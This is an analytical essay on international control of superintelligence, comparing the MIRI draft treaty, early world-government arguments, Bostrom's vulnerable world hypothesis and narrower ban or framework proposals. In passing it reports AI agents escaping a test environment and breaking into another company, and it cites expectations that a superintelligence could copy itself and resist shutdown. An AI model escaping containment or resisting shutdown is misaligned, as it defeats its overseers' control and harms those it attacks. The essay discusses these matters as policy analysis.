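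Most of the precedents for this are national. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produced it. A government that applies such a law restricts its own scientists without letting a rival's officials question them. IAEA inspectors interview operators, but only about a particular facility, and the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves chemists free to study and publish nearly anything short of weapons work. Neither regime has put so broad a field of civilian research under international control.

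### Secrets

Article X makes secrecy much harder. As under SALT I, parties may not interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, or deliberately hide things from them. A new provision requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. The technical body would have a duty similar to the IAEA's to protect the industrial secrets it learns, but it could not keep them from these two governments, which other states may worry about most.

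Each party must also protect whistleblowers. If an engineer tells the coalition about a hidden military data centre, her government may not dismiss or imprison her, and her confidentiality agreement is void. Other parties must offer her asylum. According to the paper, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its safeguards protects an informant in this way.

Any party could request a challenge inspection, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Xinjiang. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, either would need the support of three quarters of that treaty's council to block an inspection. The inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and officials could search vehicles that leave in the meantime. A state would face at most 20 challenge inspections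 a year and could reject individual inspectors.

This is a strange gap in an agreement meant mainly to assure each country that the other isn't cheating. The paper expects American and Chinese intelligence agencies, together with the inspectors already stationed at declared sites, to make up for it. That may work for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide because of their size and power use. The paper estimates that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but that finding sites with fewer than 100 could become quite difficult.

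A state that accepts inspections also gives up some of its secrets, because the inspectors would still know what they had learned even if the state later stopped cooperating.

### Trade

Export controls are the best established of these powers. During the Cold War, Western states jointly restricted sales of sensitive equipment to the Communist bloc, and nuclear suppliers still coordinate their export restrictions. Under Article VI, the technical body will normally approve sales of AI chips between parties, but sales of the machines that make the chips need the consent of the whole Council. If the Dutch company ASML, the sole maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, wanted to sell one to a factory in Arizona, both the United States and China would have to agree. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year.

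Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips. They would also need authorisation for other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. They might still rent computing power in a member country, under supervision.

### The use of force

The most drastic clause is Article XII. It lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or company if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The target need not be a party to the agreement. Except in emergencies, the attacker must first try sanctions and similar measures. It must also keep the action proportionate and publish its reasons, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government.

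Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model already in wide use, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. If a country outside the agreement trained a similar model from scratch, the parties could treat that as grounds for an attack once other measures had failed.

The target's obligations are even harder to accept. Parties promise not to regard a measured attack as a provocation and not to retaliate, even with sanctions. They would be giving up part of what most governments consider their first duty, defending their country. UN members have already accepted that the Security Council can authorise force against them, but the Security Council decides before the force is used. Under the draft, the attacking state decides, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.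 Since the Executive Council works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme. But neither target had agreed in advance to accept such attacks, and neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do so. Co-author Abecassis describes the arrangement as a "defensive military coalition". The term fits the shared threat, but members of an ordinary alliance do not agree to let the alliance attack them.

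The paper replies that states would attack a superintelligence project in any case if they understood the danger, and that clear rules could limit the damage. This is a fair point about great powers, but it is less reassuring for a small country, which gives up its right to respond to an attack and in exchange gains little practical ability to strike anyone.

### Leaving

A party may leave on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must either move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still be attacked under Article XII. According to the paper, these conditions go beyond anything readily found in earlier treaties.

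The draft's withdrawal terms are a response to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept building bombs and put up with the sanctions. Under the draft, a state that left would lose the equipment it needed to do the same with AI. Much of the list should therefore be classified differently. Letting inspectors into a data centre would be delegation if the state could send them home and keep running it. Here it can send them home only after giving up the data centre, which is a surrender for a country with a large computing industry. A country with no clusters would lose little by leaving.

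The exit terms apply to the two leaders as well, but it is unclear who would enforce them. If China left and the Council had not grown, the United States would be its only member. Any attempt to remove Chinese chips against Beijing's will would risk a war between nuclear powers. The draft leaves out stronger devices, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

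### Who loses what

The United States would lose the most in money and technology. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would require it to give up its lead and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that a treaty should ideally cost little, but admitted that this one would not always do so. China would lose its chance of overtaking the United States by building larger systems. Each country would have to let the other's officials into its laboratories. In exchange, each would get a veto over nearly everything the coalition does.

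The other parties would mostly give up less industry, but they would give up far more of their say in decisions. Taiwan's position would be especially odd. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main processors for most of the world's AI chips, but the island's disputed status would probably keep Taiwan from joining. The paper suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear plants. It would then have a party's obligations without even the right to propose an amendment.

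| Power, with the article | United States and China | Other parties | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic policy: training above 10^24 operations (IV) | Limited | Limited, at a level that others can change | Caps on nuclear tests and warships |
| Economic policy: training from 10^22 to 10^24 (IV) | Delegated, partly to each other | Delegated to both powers and the technical body | Nuclear safeguards, which do not require a rival's approval |
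| Property and territory: chip clusters (V, VII) | Delegated | Delegated, but surrendered if the Council can disable the chips | Nuclear safeguards, except for the remote switch |
| Science (VIII, IX) | Limited at home, with checks delegated | The same, with less influence over the rules | National secrecy laws |
| Secrets (IV, X) | Delegated, with a veto on challenge inspections | Delegated, and surrendered once disclosed | Chemical weapons and nuclear inspections, except for the unfiltered sharing |
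| Trade (VI) | Limited, with a veto on sales of machinery | Delegated | Nuclear and Cold War export controls |
| Defence: no retaliation (XII) | Limited | Limited | None in either treaty |
| Consent to new obligations (XIV) | Kept | Surrendered by states that cannot afford to leave | None in either treaty |
| Leaving with one's equipment (XV) | Surrendered on paper | Surrendered | None that the authors found |

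The table leaves out states that never join because they would legally keep every power it lists. They would still face a chip embargo, possible sanctions, foreign surveillance and the threat of attack if they built large models. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced restrictions on nuclear trade, but the treaty did not authorise its members to bomb those countries' reactors.

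Much of this inequality comes from the two-member Council, which could be replaced without changing the limits on AI. MIRI has published another version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, as a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets nearly the same limits but gives every party one vote in a conference. The conference elects ten members of a fifteen-seat council, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats without a veto.

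The council needs only a majority for most decisions, including approving a challenge inspection, so eight countries could send inspectors into Nevada over American objections. An amendment takes effect only if every party accepts it or, when the council recommends it, if no party rejects it within 90 days. The agency would keep the details of a declared training run confidential unless it found a violation.

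That version would pool several of the powers that the two-power draft gives to Washington and Beijing. An ordinary state would get a vote, a chance of a council seat and protection against unwanted amendments. The United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on inspections of their own laboratories. MIRI acknowledges that a more centralised body requires more trust, and says a bilateral arrangement would sacrifice the least autonomy, though this is true only for the two countries that run it.

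## The case for an authority above states

The MIRI draft would take a great deal of power from states, but only to stop one technology. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell had gone further within weeks of Hiroshima. They argued that states could no longer protect their people from the most destructive weapons, and that only an authority above states could. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended their argument to weapons that nobody has invented yet.

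### Einstein's world government

Albert Einstein argued in *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945) that war was bound to come "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power", and that the bomb had only made it more destructive. He thought the next war might kill two thirds of humanity, but expected enough people and books to survive for civilisation to recover. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that Raymond Swing had ghost-written the article, but Einstein made the case again in January 1946. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, he said it was virtually impossible to prevent war while sovereign states had their own armaments.

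Einstein wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to hand all their military strength and the secret of the bomb to a world government. He proposed that Moscow write the first draft of the constitution to reduce Soviet distrust. Smaller countries could join later or stay out. The new government could intervene wherever a minority oppressed the majority and made war more likely, and he named Argentina and Spain as examples. He admitted that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but he did not think conditions there threatened peace. The Soviet Union probably would not have joined without that exemption, and the exemption shows how unequally the power to intervene might be applied.

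Einstein feared that a world government could become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. He also rejected a gradual approach, because other countries would grow suspicious while America kept the secret of the bomb. By the time of *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he thought that nothing had been done to make the world safer. In a passage from that year, quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he added that no member should be allowed to secede, even at the risk of civil war. This would be a full surrender of sovereignty, and accepting that risk is a large concession, since a civil war between former great powers could be as destructive as the war the government was meant to prevent.

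The plan had a more practical weakness. Two weeks before Einstein's article reached newspapers, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) pointed out in *The Atomic Issue* that nobody could entrust the secret to an international commission, because most of it was not secret. Scientists had known the underlying principles for decades, and Einstein himself expected other countries to build the bomb before long. Handing over the secret might have shown good faith, but it would not have given the world government any control.

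### Russell and the next war

Russell was writing *The Bomb and Civilization* three days after Hiroshima, and he learned of the bombing of Nagasaki while working on it. The text, republished by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, proposed an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, a plan that did not depend on secrecy. The authority would take over all uranium supplies, all existing bombs and the plants that made them, with enough troops to guard them. Russell expected wars to cease then, apart from an occasional brief revolt.

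Russell immediately called this Utopian, because neither Washington nor Moscow would give up the means of destroying the other. He considered a second route, in which the United States used its temporary monopoly to disarm every country that refused a close military alliance with it. He thought this might take one or two short wars, and that it was less desirable but better than the end of civilised life. He doubted that the Americans would do it. Two weeks after the article appeared, he wrote to a friend that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it. He later did so conditionally: he wanted the Soviets to accept world government or international control of atomic energy, and advocated war if they refused. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this from an outright call for war.

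In December 1947 he explained why a treaty would not be enough. According to The Spectator (1947), he dismissed resolutions outlawing the bomb as futile but approved of the American proposals for international control and inspection, which became the basis of the 1946 plan for atomic energy. He thought such a system might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but that they would start again once a war began, and that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent this.

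Inspectors can remove bombs but not the knowledge of how to make them, and a country that expects to lose a war has little reason to keep its promise not to build them. This is the best argument from the period for going beyond a treaty. An authority with a monopoly on nuclear weapons has a similar weakness, though, since the monopoly lasts only as long as no one can seize the authority's weapons or secretly build their own.

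### The world federalists

The world federalists wanted an authority that could act on individuals as well as governments. Their movement held its first congress at Montreux, Switzerland, in August 1947. In the opening speech, quoted in Democracy Without Borders' *The Montreux Declaration for federal world government revisited*, the Swiss international lawyer Max Habicht called for a world parliament that would make laws by majority vote, courts to interpret them, and a police force "to compel every human being anywhere in the world" to obey them.

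If rules are enforced against individuals, international police can arrest a weapons engineer without bombing her country. But they must be able to enter that country and overpower anyone who protects her, so the country cannot keep an army strong enough to stop them. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, each government would punish violations at home.

The World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947) described the danger in stronger terms than Einstein had, declaring that mankind could not survive another world conflict. A newspaper notice of the time, *Union for World Government*, reports that the federalists hoped to convene a world constituent assembly in 1950, only three years after the declaration.

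No world government was formed, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Anyone who expected a nuclear war within a few years was wrong. Einstein's claim is harder to refute because he gave no date. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one is 0.99^81, or 44%. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance is 92%. Those 81 years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Over another 200 years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would be 13% at the higher rate and 82% at the lower. But a world government could also break down, and creating one would not reduce the danger unless its yearly chance of nuclear civil war were lower than the chance of nuclear war between states.

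### The urn of inventions

The long peace may have lasted partly because nuclear weapons are hard to make. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) begins its argument for stronger authority with the possibility that the next weapon will be easier to make.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot put a ball back.

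Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world, so sooner or later people would have started to destroy cities.

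The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
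- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction, but wants the harm to be large enough that people who value privacy or national independence might reasonably give up some of either to prevent it.

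### Which dangers need a global authority

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how they would cause devastation, and the type determines the remedy.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Domestic policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Needed everywhere | Needed if any state will not do the policing |
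| 2a | A few powerful actors have reasons to do something devastating | "Safe first strike" | Little help, and may worsen rivalry | Needed |
| 2b | A great many actors do small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Needed if states leave the costs to others |
| 0 | Everyone overlooks a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little help | Little help on its own |

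The last type shows a limit of the argument. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients. A world government advised by the same scientists could have made the same mistake.

Type 2a is closest to what Einstein and Russell feared. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles in submarines and retaliate after an attack. Bostrom imagines that technology had instead made submarines easy to track and launches hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have survived almost unharmed.

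The incentive can be put in numbers. Let peace be worth 1 to a state, let being struck first be worth 0, and let striking first be worth *s*. If the state thinks its rival will attack with probability *q*, waiting is worth 1 − *q*, so striking is better once

*q* > 1 − *s*.

When the rival can retaliate, a first strike would preserve almost none of what the attacker has, so even a frightened government should wait. If a first strike would preserve 90%, a government that sees a 10% chance of being attacked has enough reason to strike. Each government also knows that the other is making this calculation, which raises both governments' estimates of the chance of being attacked.

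Better police in either country would not help, because the governments themselves are the danger. Bostrom's solution is an authority that orders all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspects those states as intrusively as necessary. It might keep an arsenal of its own in case a state cheats. He calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists. That is true mostly because an authority counts as effective only if it can make a nuclear power obey, and creating such an authority is the difficult part.

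Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the same class as a safe first strike.

### One unwilling state

A government can sometimes remove a Type 1 danger within its own borders, but at a great loss of privacy. In Bostrom's extreme example, every citizen wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

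The case for a global authority is that one country's refusal to act could endanger all the others. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. He thinks that more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter by punishment. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them tried to use such a weapon, police who stopped 99.99% of attempts would miss 0.8 on average and have about a 45% chance of stopping them all. If police everywhere else were perfect but one country of 8 million people did nothing, that country would still have eight such people, any of whom could kill billions.

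A peaceful, well-run state might refuse because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom nevertheless compares such a state to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists, and he regards it as unacceptable for even one state to lack the necessary safeguards. Overriding the refusal would let outsiders decide how a government polices its own citizens, which would violate the core of what Krasner calls Vattelian sovereignty. This authority might have to reach into every home, whereas the MIRI draft lets outsiders into data centres and laboratories.

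### Decades to build, days to use

Bostrom thinks that if governments wait until such a danger appears before creating the authority, they could run out of time. They must be persuaded that they need an agreement, negotiate the details and set up institutions. By the time the last holdout is ready to sign, another country may have changed its mind. After several decades of effort on nuclear weapons, a danger that every side recognised, states had achieved only limited disarmament. The warning of a new danger could be much shorter. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. In the worst case, governments would have hours or days to act.

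The timing argument has two difficulties. The shortest warnings belong to Type 1, where the main remedy is policing at home. A global authority is most clearly needed for Type 2a, where the danger usually comes from large state projects that take years. The first atomic bomb, for example, came twelve years after Szilard's idea. But twelve years was not long enough for governments to agree on controls, and the work was secret for the last few of them, so the argument still holds in a weaker form.

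The other difficulty is that states would have to grant the authority power to deal with dangers that nobody can yet describe, whereas in the *Wimbledon* case Germany had accepted a definite duty about one canal. Bostrom suggests building the means of surveillance in advance and leaving most of them unused, but he admits that even an unused system would make oppression easier.

States have not always been slow to act. Bostrom himself notes that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer. But that danger had a known cause, and the protocol did not require any country to give up its weapons.

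### What the hypothesis leaves open

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also gives no verdict on whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall, although critics often treat the paper as a plan for a world police state. The paper says almost nothing about their drawbacks, beyond a short passage that includes the warning that a world government would be a single point of failure.

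Bostrom also leaves open who would hold the power. His hypothesis allows for one superpower becoming so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This case is covered by "singleton", a term he had coined earlier. *What is a Singleton* (2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

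The federalists wanted an authority that could prevent war and a parliament through which people would govern it, but the idea of a singleton separates the two. The danger is a reason only for the authority. Russell's American-led league would have been a singleton if it had worked, and so would the victor's empire that Einstein expected if states failed to agree. A dominant superpower would keep its own independence while every other state lost theirs. The case for a world parliament therefore needs a further argument, from fairness or from the risk of abuse.

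### How likely is a black ball?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a 2018 version of the paper in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had never seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage, with anything from guns and germs to computer hacking, though many people in technology believe they are. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone could not kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg had looked at an index of weapon lethality, which rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

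This is good evidence against a steady rise. The best answer is that Bostrom's argument does not need one. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make, nobody could have predicted it from earlier trends in rifles or dynamite. A contagious virus also copies itself, so the number of deaths is not tied to the attacker's budget.

But if past weapons reveal so little about the next one, they cannot support the hypothesis either. Suppose humanity has drawn 1,000 balls, none of them black. Someone who began by treating every proportion of black balls as equally likely should now put the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 at about 50%. Someone who began with even odds that the urn has no black balls, and spread the remaining half evenly over every proportion, should put it at about 1 in 2,000. The record is the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the starting assumptions. The record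 may also be misleading, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball might not have survived to count. Studies of particular technologies, such as what it would take to engineer a pandemic, are more likely to settle the matter than any general argument about invention.

Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can favour less governance as well as more, and it is hard to weigh one unlikely disaster against another. His later Overcoming Bias post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, gives examples that favour less, including a world government that decays or competently pursues bad values. Bostrom can reply that he only adds one consideration to the balance, and that ignoring a possible disaster because it is unlikely would be a mistake. That is fair, but if the hypothesis is only one consideration, it cannot justify a transfer of authority until someone has assessed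 the dangers of that authority with equal care.

### How many people would use it?

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, and those who do may lack the skill or help they would need. The risk depends on how many people are both willing and able. If 8,000 people were willing, but only one person in 10,000 could make the weapon and the willing were no more skilled than anyone else, the expected number who were both would be 0.8.

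Bostrom answers that even this number may be too many for the worst weapons. New people who would use them grow up, and technologies get easier to use. Such people do exist, since the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But his estimate of one in a million is only a guess, and the need for near-perfect surveillance depends on that number and on how easy the weapon is to make.

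Governments could instead try to reduce the number of would-be destroyers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes doing this by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalises many of them. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel is not evidence of how common such a path is, but if Ćirković is right, an oppressive surveillance system could create some of the people it was meant to catch.

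Bostrom doubts that the size of the group matters much. He estimates that halving it would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a future weapon would require. If that number could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the group shrinks it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order, and prevents 0.3 / 3 = 10% of the disasters. If the uncertainty covers six orders, the figure is 5%. By the same reasoning, a surveillance system that doubled the group would increase the risk by only about the same amount, which weakens both Ćirković's warning and his remedy.

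Motives matter more when only a few people or governments have the power to act. If a new technique needs a specialised laboratory, screening the staff could delay misuse by several years. The ability to strike first safely would not alarm rivals who trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do. Such trust would remove the danger without taking authority from either state, though Bostrom thinks it would be difficult to create.

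### Could technology policy do instead?

Trying to stop all invention would be hopeless, and Bostrom thinks success would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build.

Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery and then proposes to police the results. He thinks researchers should first map which technologies lead to which others, so that they can identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid developing them. He compares this to a good mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts work together. His reply to those who say the task is too complex is that experts have often declared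 feasible inventions impossible.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that a mechanic has seen the same fault before. A map of dangerous inventions would also help the people it was meant to stop, which is the same problem Szilard faced. And once the map showed a black ball, every country capable of developing it would have to refrain from doing so. That would still require some international agreement, but the agreement could cover one line of research and leave a state's other powers alone.

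Defences are more promising. If vaccines, masks and air filters became good and cheap enough to stop any engineered virus, such a virus would no longer be a black ball. Defences would have to be in place before an attack, and some weapons may have no adequate defence. But a defence can end a vulnerability that an authority could only manage.

Bostrom advises starting with limited measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, making suppliers check their customers, screening the staff of certain laboratories and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. He warns that these would protect against only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a limited time. However, states could begin all of them without creating an authority above themselves.

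## The case for a treaty limited to one danger

A treaty on a single technology would go further than Bostrom's first steps but stop short of Einstein's world government. Its supporters want states to accept binding limits on superintelligence and keep all their other powers. The MIRI draft is the most detailed version, but a government that values its independence needs a reason to sign it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, and Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argue that a ban would protect national sovereignty because superintelligence would end it.

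### A small loss to prevent a larger one

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Browne calls a nuclear weapon an instrument because people decide whether to use it. He expects a superintelligence to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. He argues that a country that built one would in effect give the weapon control over itself, which would "strip all states of their sovereignty", including the builder. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes swarms of autonomous systems that could overpower governments and their security forces. He repeated the call for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Time, September 2026) and urged governments not to wait for another warning.

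Such a system would leave governments unable to rule even at home, and recognition by other states would then be worth little. A ban with inspection takes away a state's freedom to build one kind of machine and some of its freedom from outside authority, but the state keeps control of its taxes, courts, borders and most of its defence.

Rough numbers show when the exchange is worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that superintelligence ends a state's sovereignty without a treaty, *t* the chance with one, and *c* the share of its sovereignty that the treaty costs. Signing leaves the state with more sovereignty on average if (1 − *c*)(1 − *t*) > 1 − *r*, which means

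*c* < (*r* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

Suppose *r* is 15%, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use for a catastrophe in a race. If the treaty lowers the chance to 5%, the state should accept any treaty that costs less than about 10.5% of its sovereignty. If the treaty lowers it only to 14%, the limit is 1.2%. A grave danger is therefore not enough to justify the loss, because the treaty also has to work. (Nobody can really measure sovereignty in percentages, and the formula ignores the deaths, which are a further reason to sign.)

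The argument is most persuasive to countries that have no prospect of building superintelligence. If the United States built one and kept control of it, Kenya would be at Washington's mercy, and it would be no better off if the United States lost control. But an American government that expects to stay in control may think superintelligence would strengthen its sovereignty at everyone else's expense. Browne's claim that no state has an interest in the technology holds only for governments that believe nobody could control it, and the two governments whose consent matters most have the most reason to hope it can be controlled.

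The evidence for that belief is incomplete. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Developers can evidently lose control of existing systems, but breaking into a company is far from overpowering a government. *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) warns against waiting for better proof, because by then banks, armies and hospitals might depend so heavily on AI that switching it off would itself be a disaster. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't establish how much sovereignty a government should give up.

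### Why one country's ban is not enough

Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would do this and require the government to promote an international ban. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. A country gives up no sovereignty by passing a national ban, because its legislature can repeal it.

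But a British ban would stop only developers in Britain. Miotti points out in the online magazine Persuasion that even if one scientist learned how to control a superintelligence, another company or country could still rush ahead with an uncontrolled one. In the two-state race, the state that stops alone also gets the worst result.

Browne and Miotti therefore want a coalition, and Miotti would begin with bilateral agreements. The most important pair is the United States and China, which have the leading projects. The *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop drafted with an AI model for his newsletter Sinocism, would have the two countries start with dangers that threaten both and later extend the rules that work to other states.

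Supporters have some reason to expect other countries to follow. Most countries can't build a superintelligence, so they would lose little by agreeing not to. Those that refused would struggle to obtain advanced chips, because so few companies make them. Miotti also proposes that members use sanctions and share intelligence against anyone outside the group who tries to build a superintelligence.

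The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, the treaty took effect in 1970, and nearly every country eventually joined. Yet France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. Similarly, two leading AI powers can probably bring in countries that depend on them, but may wait decades for more self-sufficient countries to join. Pressure through chip supplies would also work less well on China, which is building its own chip industry, so it cannot replace an agreement between the United States and China.

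### Five designs for an institution

People who agree on a narrow treaty can still disagree about who should run it. Proposals also differ in what they require of states and how they treat those that stay out.

| Design | What a state must do | What it gives up | Pressure on non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with inspection | Forbid superintelligence at home and let others check | The right to build it, and some control over access to data centres | Chip embargo and sanctions, and in the MIRI draft force |
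| Certification of countries | Regulate AI to a common standard and open its regulator to outside audit | The final judgement on whether its own oversight is good enough | Loss of trade in chips and AI services |
| Joint international laboratory | Leave the most dangerous projects to a shared institution | The means of building such systems alone | Needs a separate ban or embargo |
| Framework convention with protocols | Accept general aims, then decide on each protocol | Little at first, more with each protocol | Depends on the protocol |
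| Several overlapping bodies | Join those that suit it | Only what each body requires | Usually none |

Miotti's ban is lighter than MIRI's because it would not subject states to a powerful council. He says it "does not mean a global regulator", since each country would pass its own law and the coalition would deter outsiders. But somebody would still have to decide whether a country had broken its promise. Without a common inspectorate, each government would rely on its own spies and satellites, and small countries would mostly have to trust the large ones.

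Certification would leave even more control with national governments. Inspectors would examine a country's regulator, and the country would go on licensing its own companies. American officials already do something similar in aviation. They assess whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. The threat works because airlines want access to the American market. Certification would work less well on determined states than on careless companies, because a secret government project to build superintelligence would have no customers to lose and the country's own regulator would be unlikely to report it.

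A joint laboratory could end the race by putting the rivals' scientists in the same institution, but only if members also closed their own competing projects. The term can also refer, confusingly, to a laboratory that would add another competitor to the race. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), for example, announced a plan by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for "mid-sized economies" to build advanced models together so that they would not depend on foreign ones.

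### The CIGI framework convention

Some governments will accept general aims long before they accept inspectors. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a treaty designed for this situation. States would first sign a convention with an objective, some principles and a regular conference. They would then negotiate separate protocols, and a state could sign one and refuse another. One principle is that joint action must be strong enough to work but "infringe as little as possible on state sovereignty".

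The first protocol would cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and its demands would rise with the assessed risk of an AI system.

| Assessed risk | Rule | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Each country decides for itself | Nothing |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national authorities may issue under common standards | The freedom to set lower standards |
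| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system | The right to build it alone |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist | The right to build it at all |

Of these designs, this one requires states to give up the least sovereignty, provided that somebody can tell which row a system belongs in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, where plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. By that standard, an AI system with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would be 100 times too dangerous, and the catastrophe could be far worse than a meltdown. But engineers can study how a reactor fails, while experts' estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from almost none to almost certain disaster.

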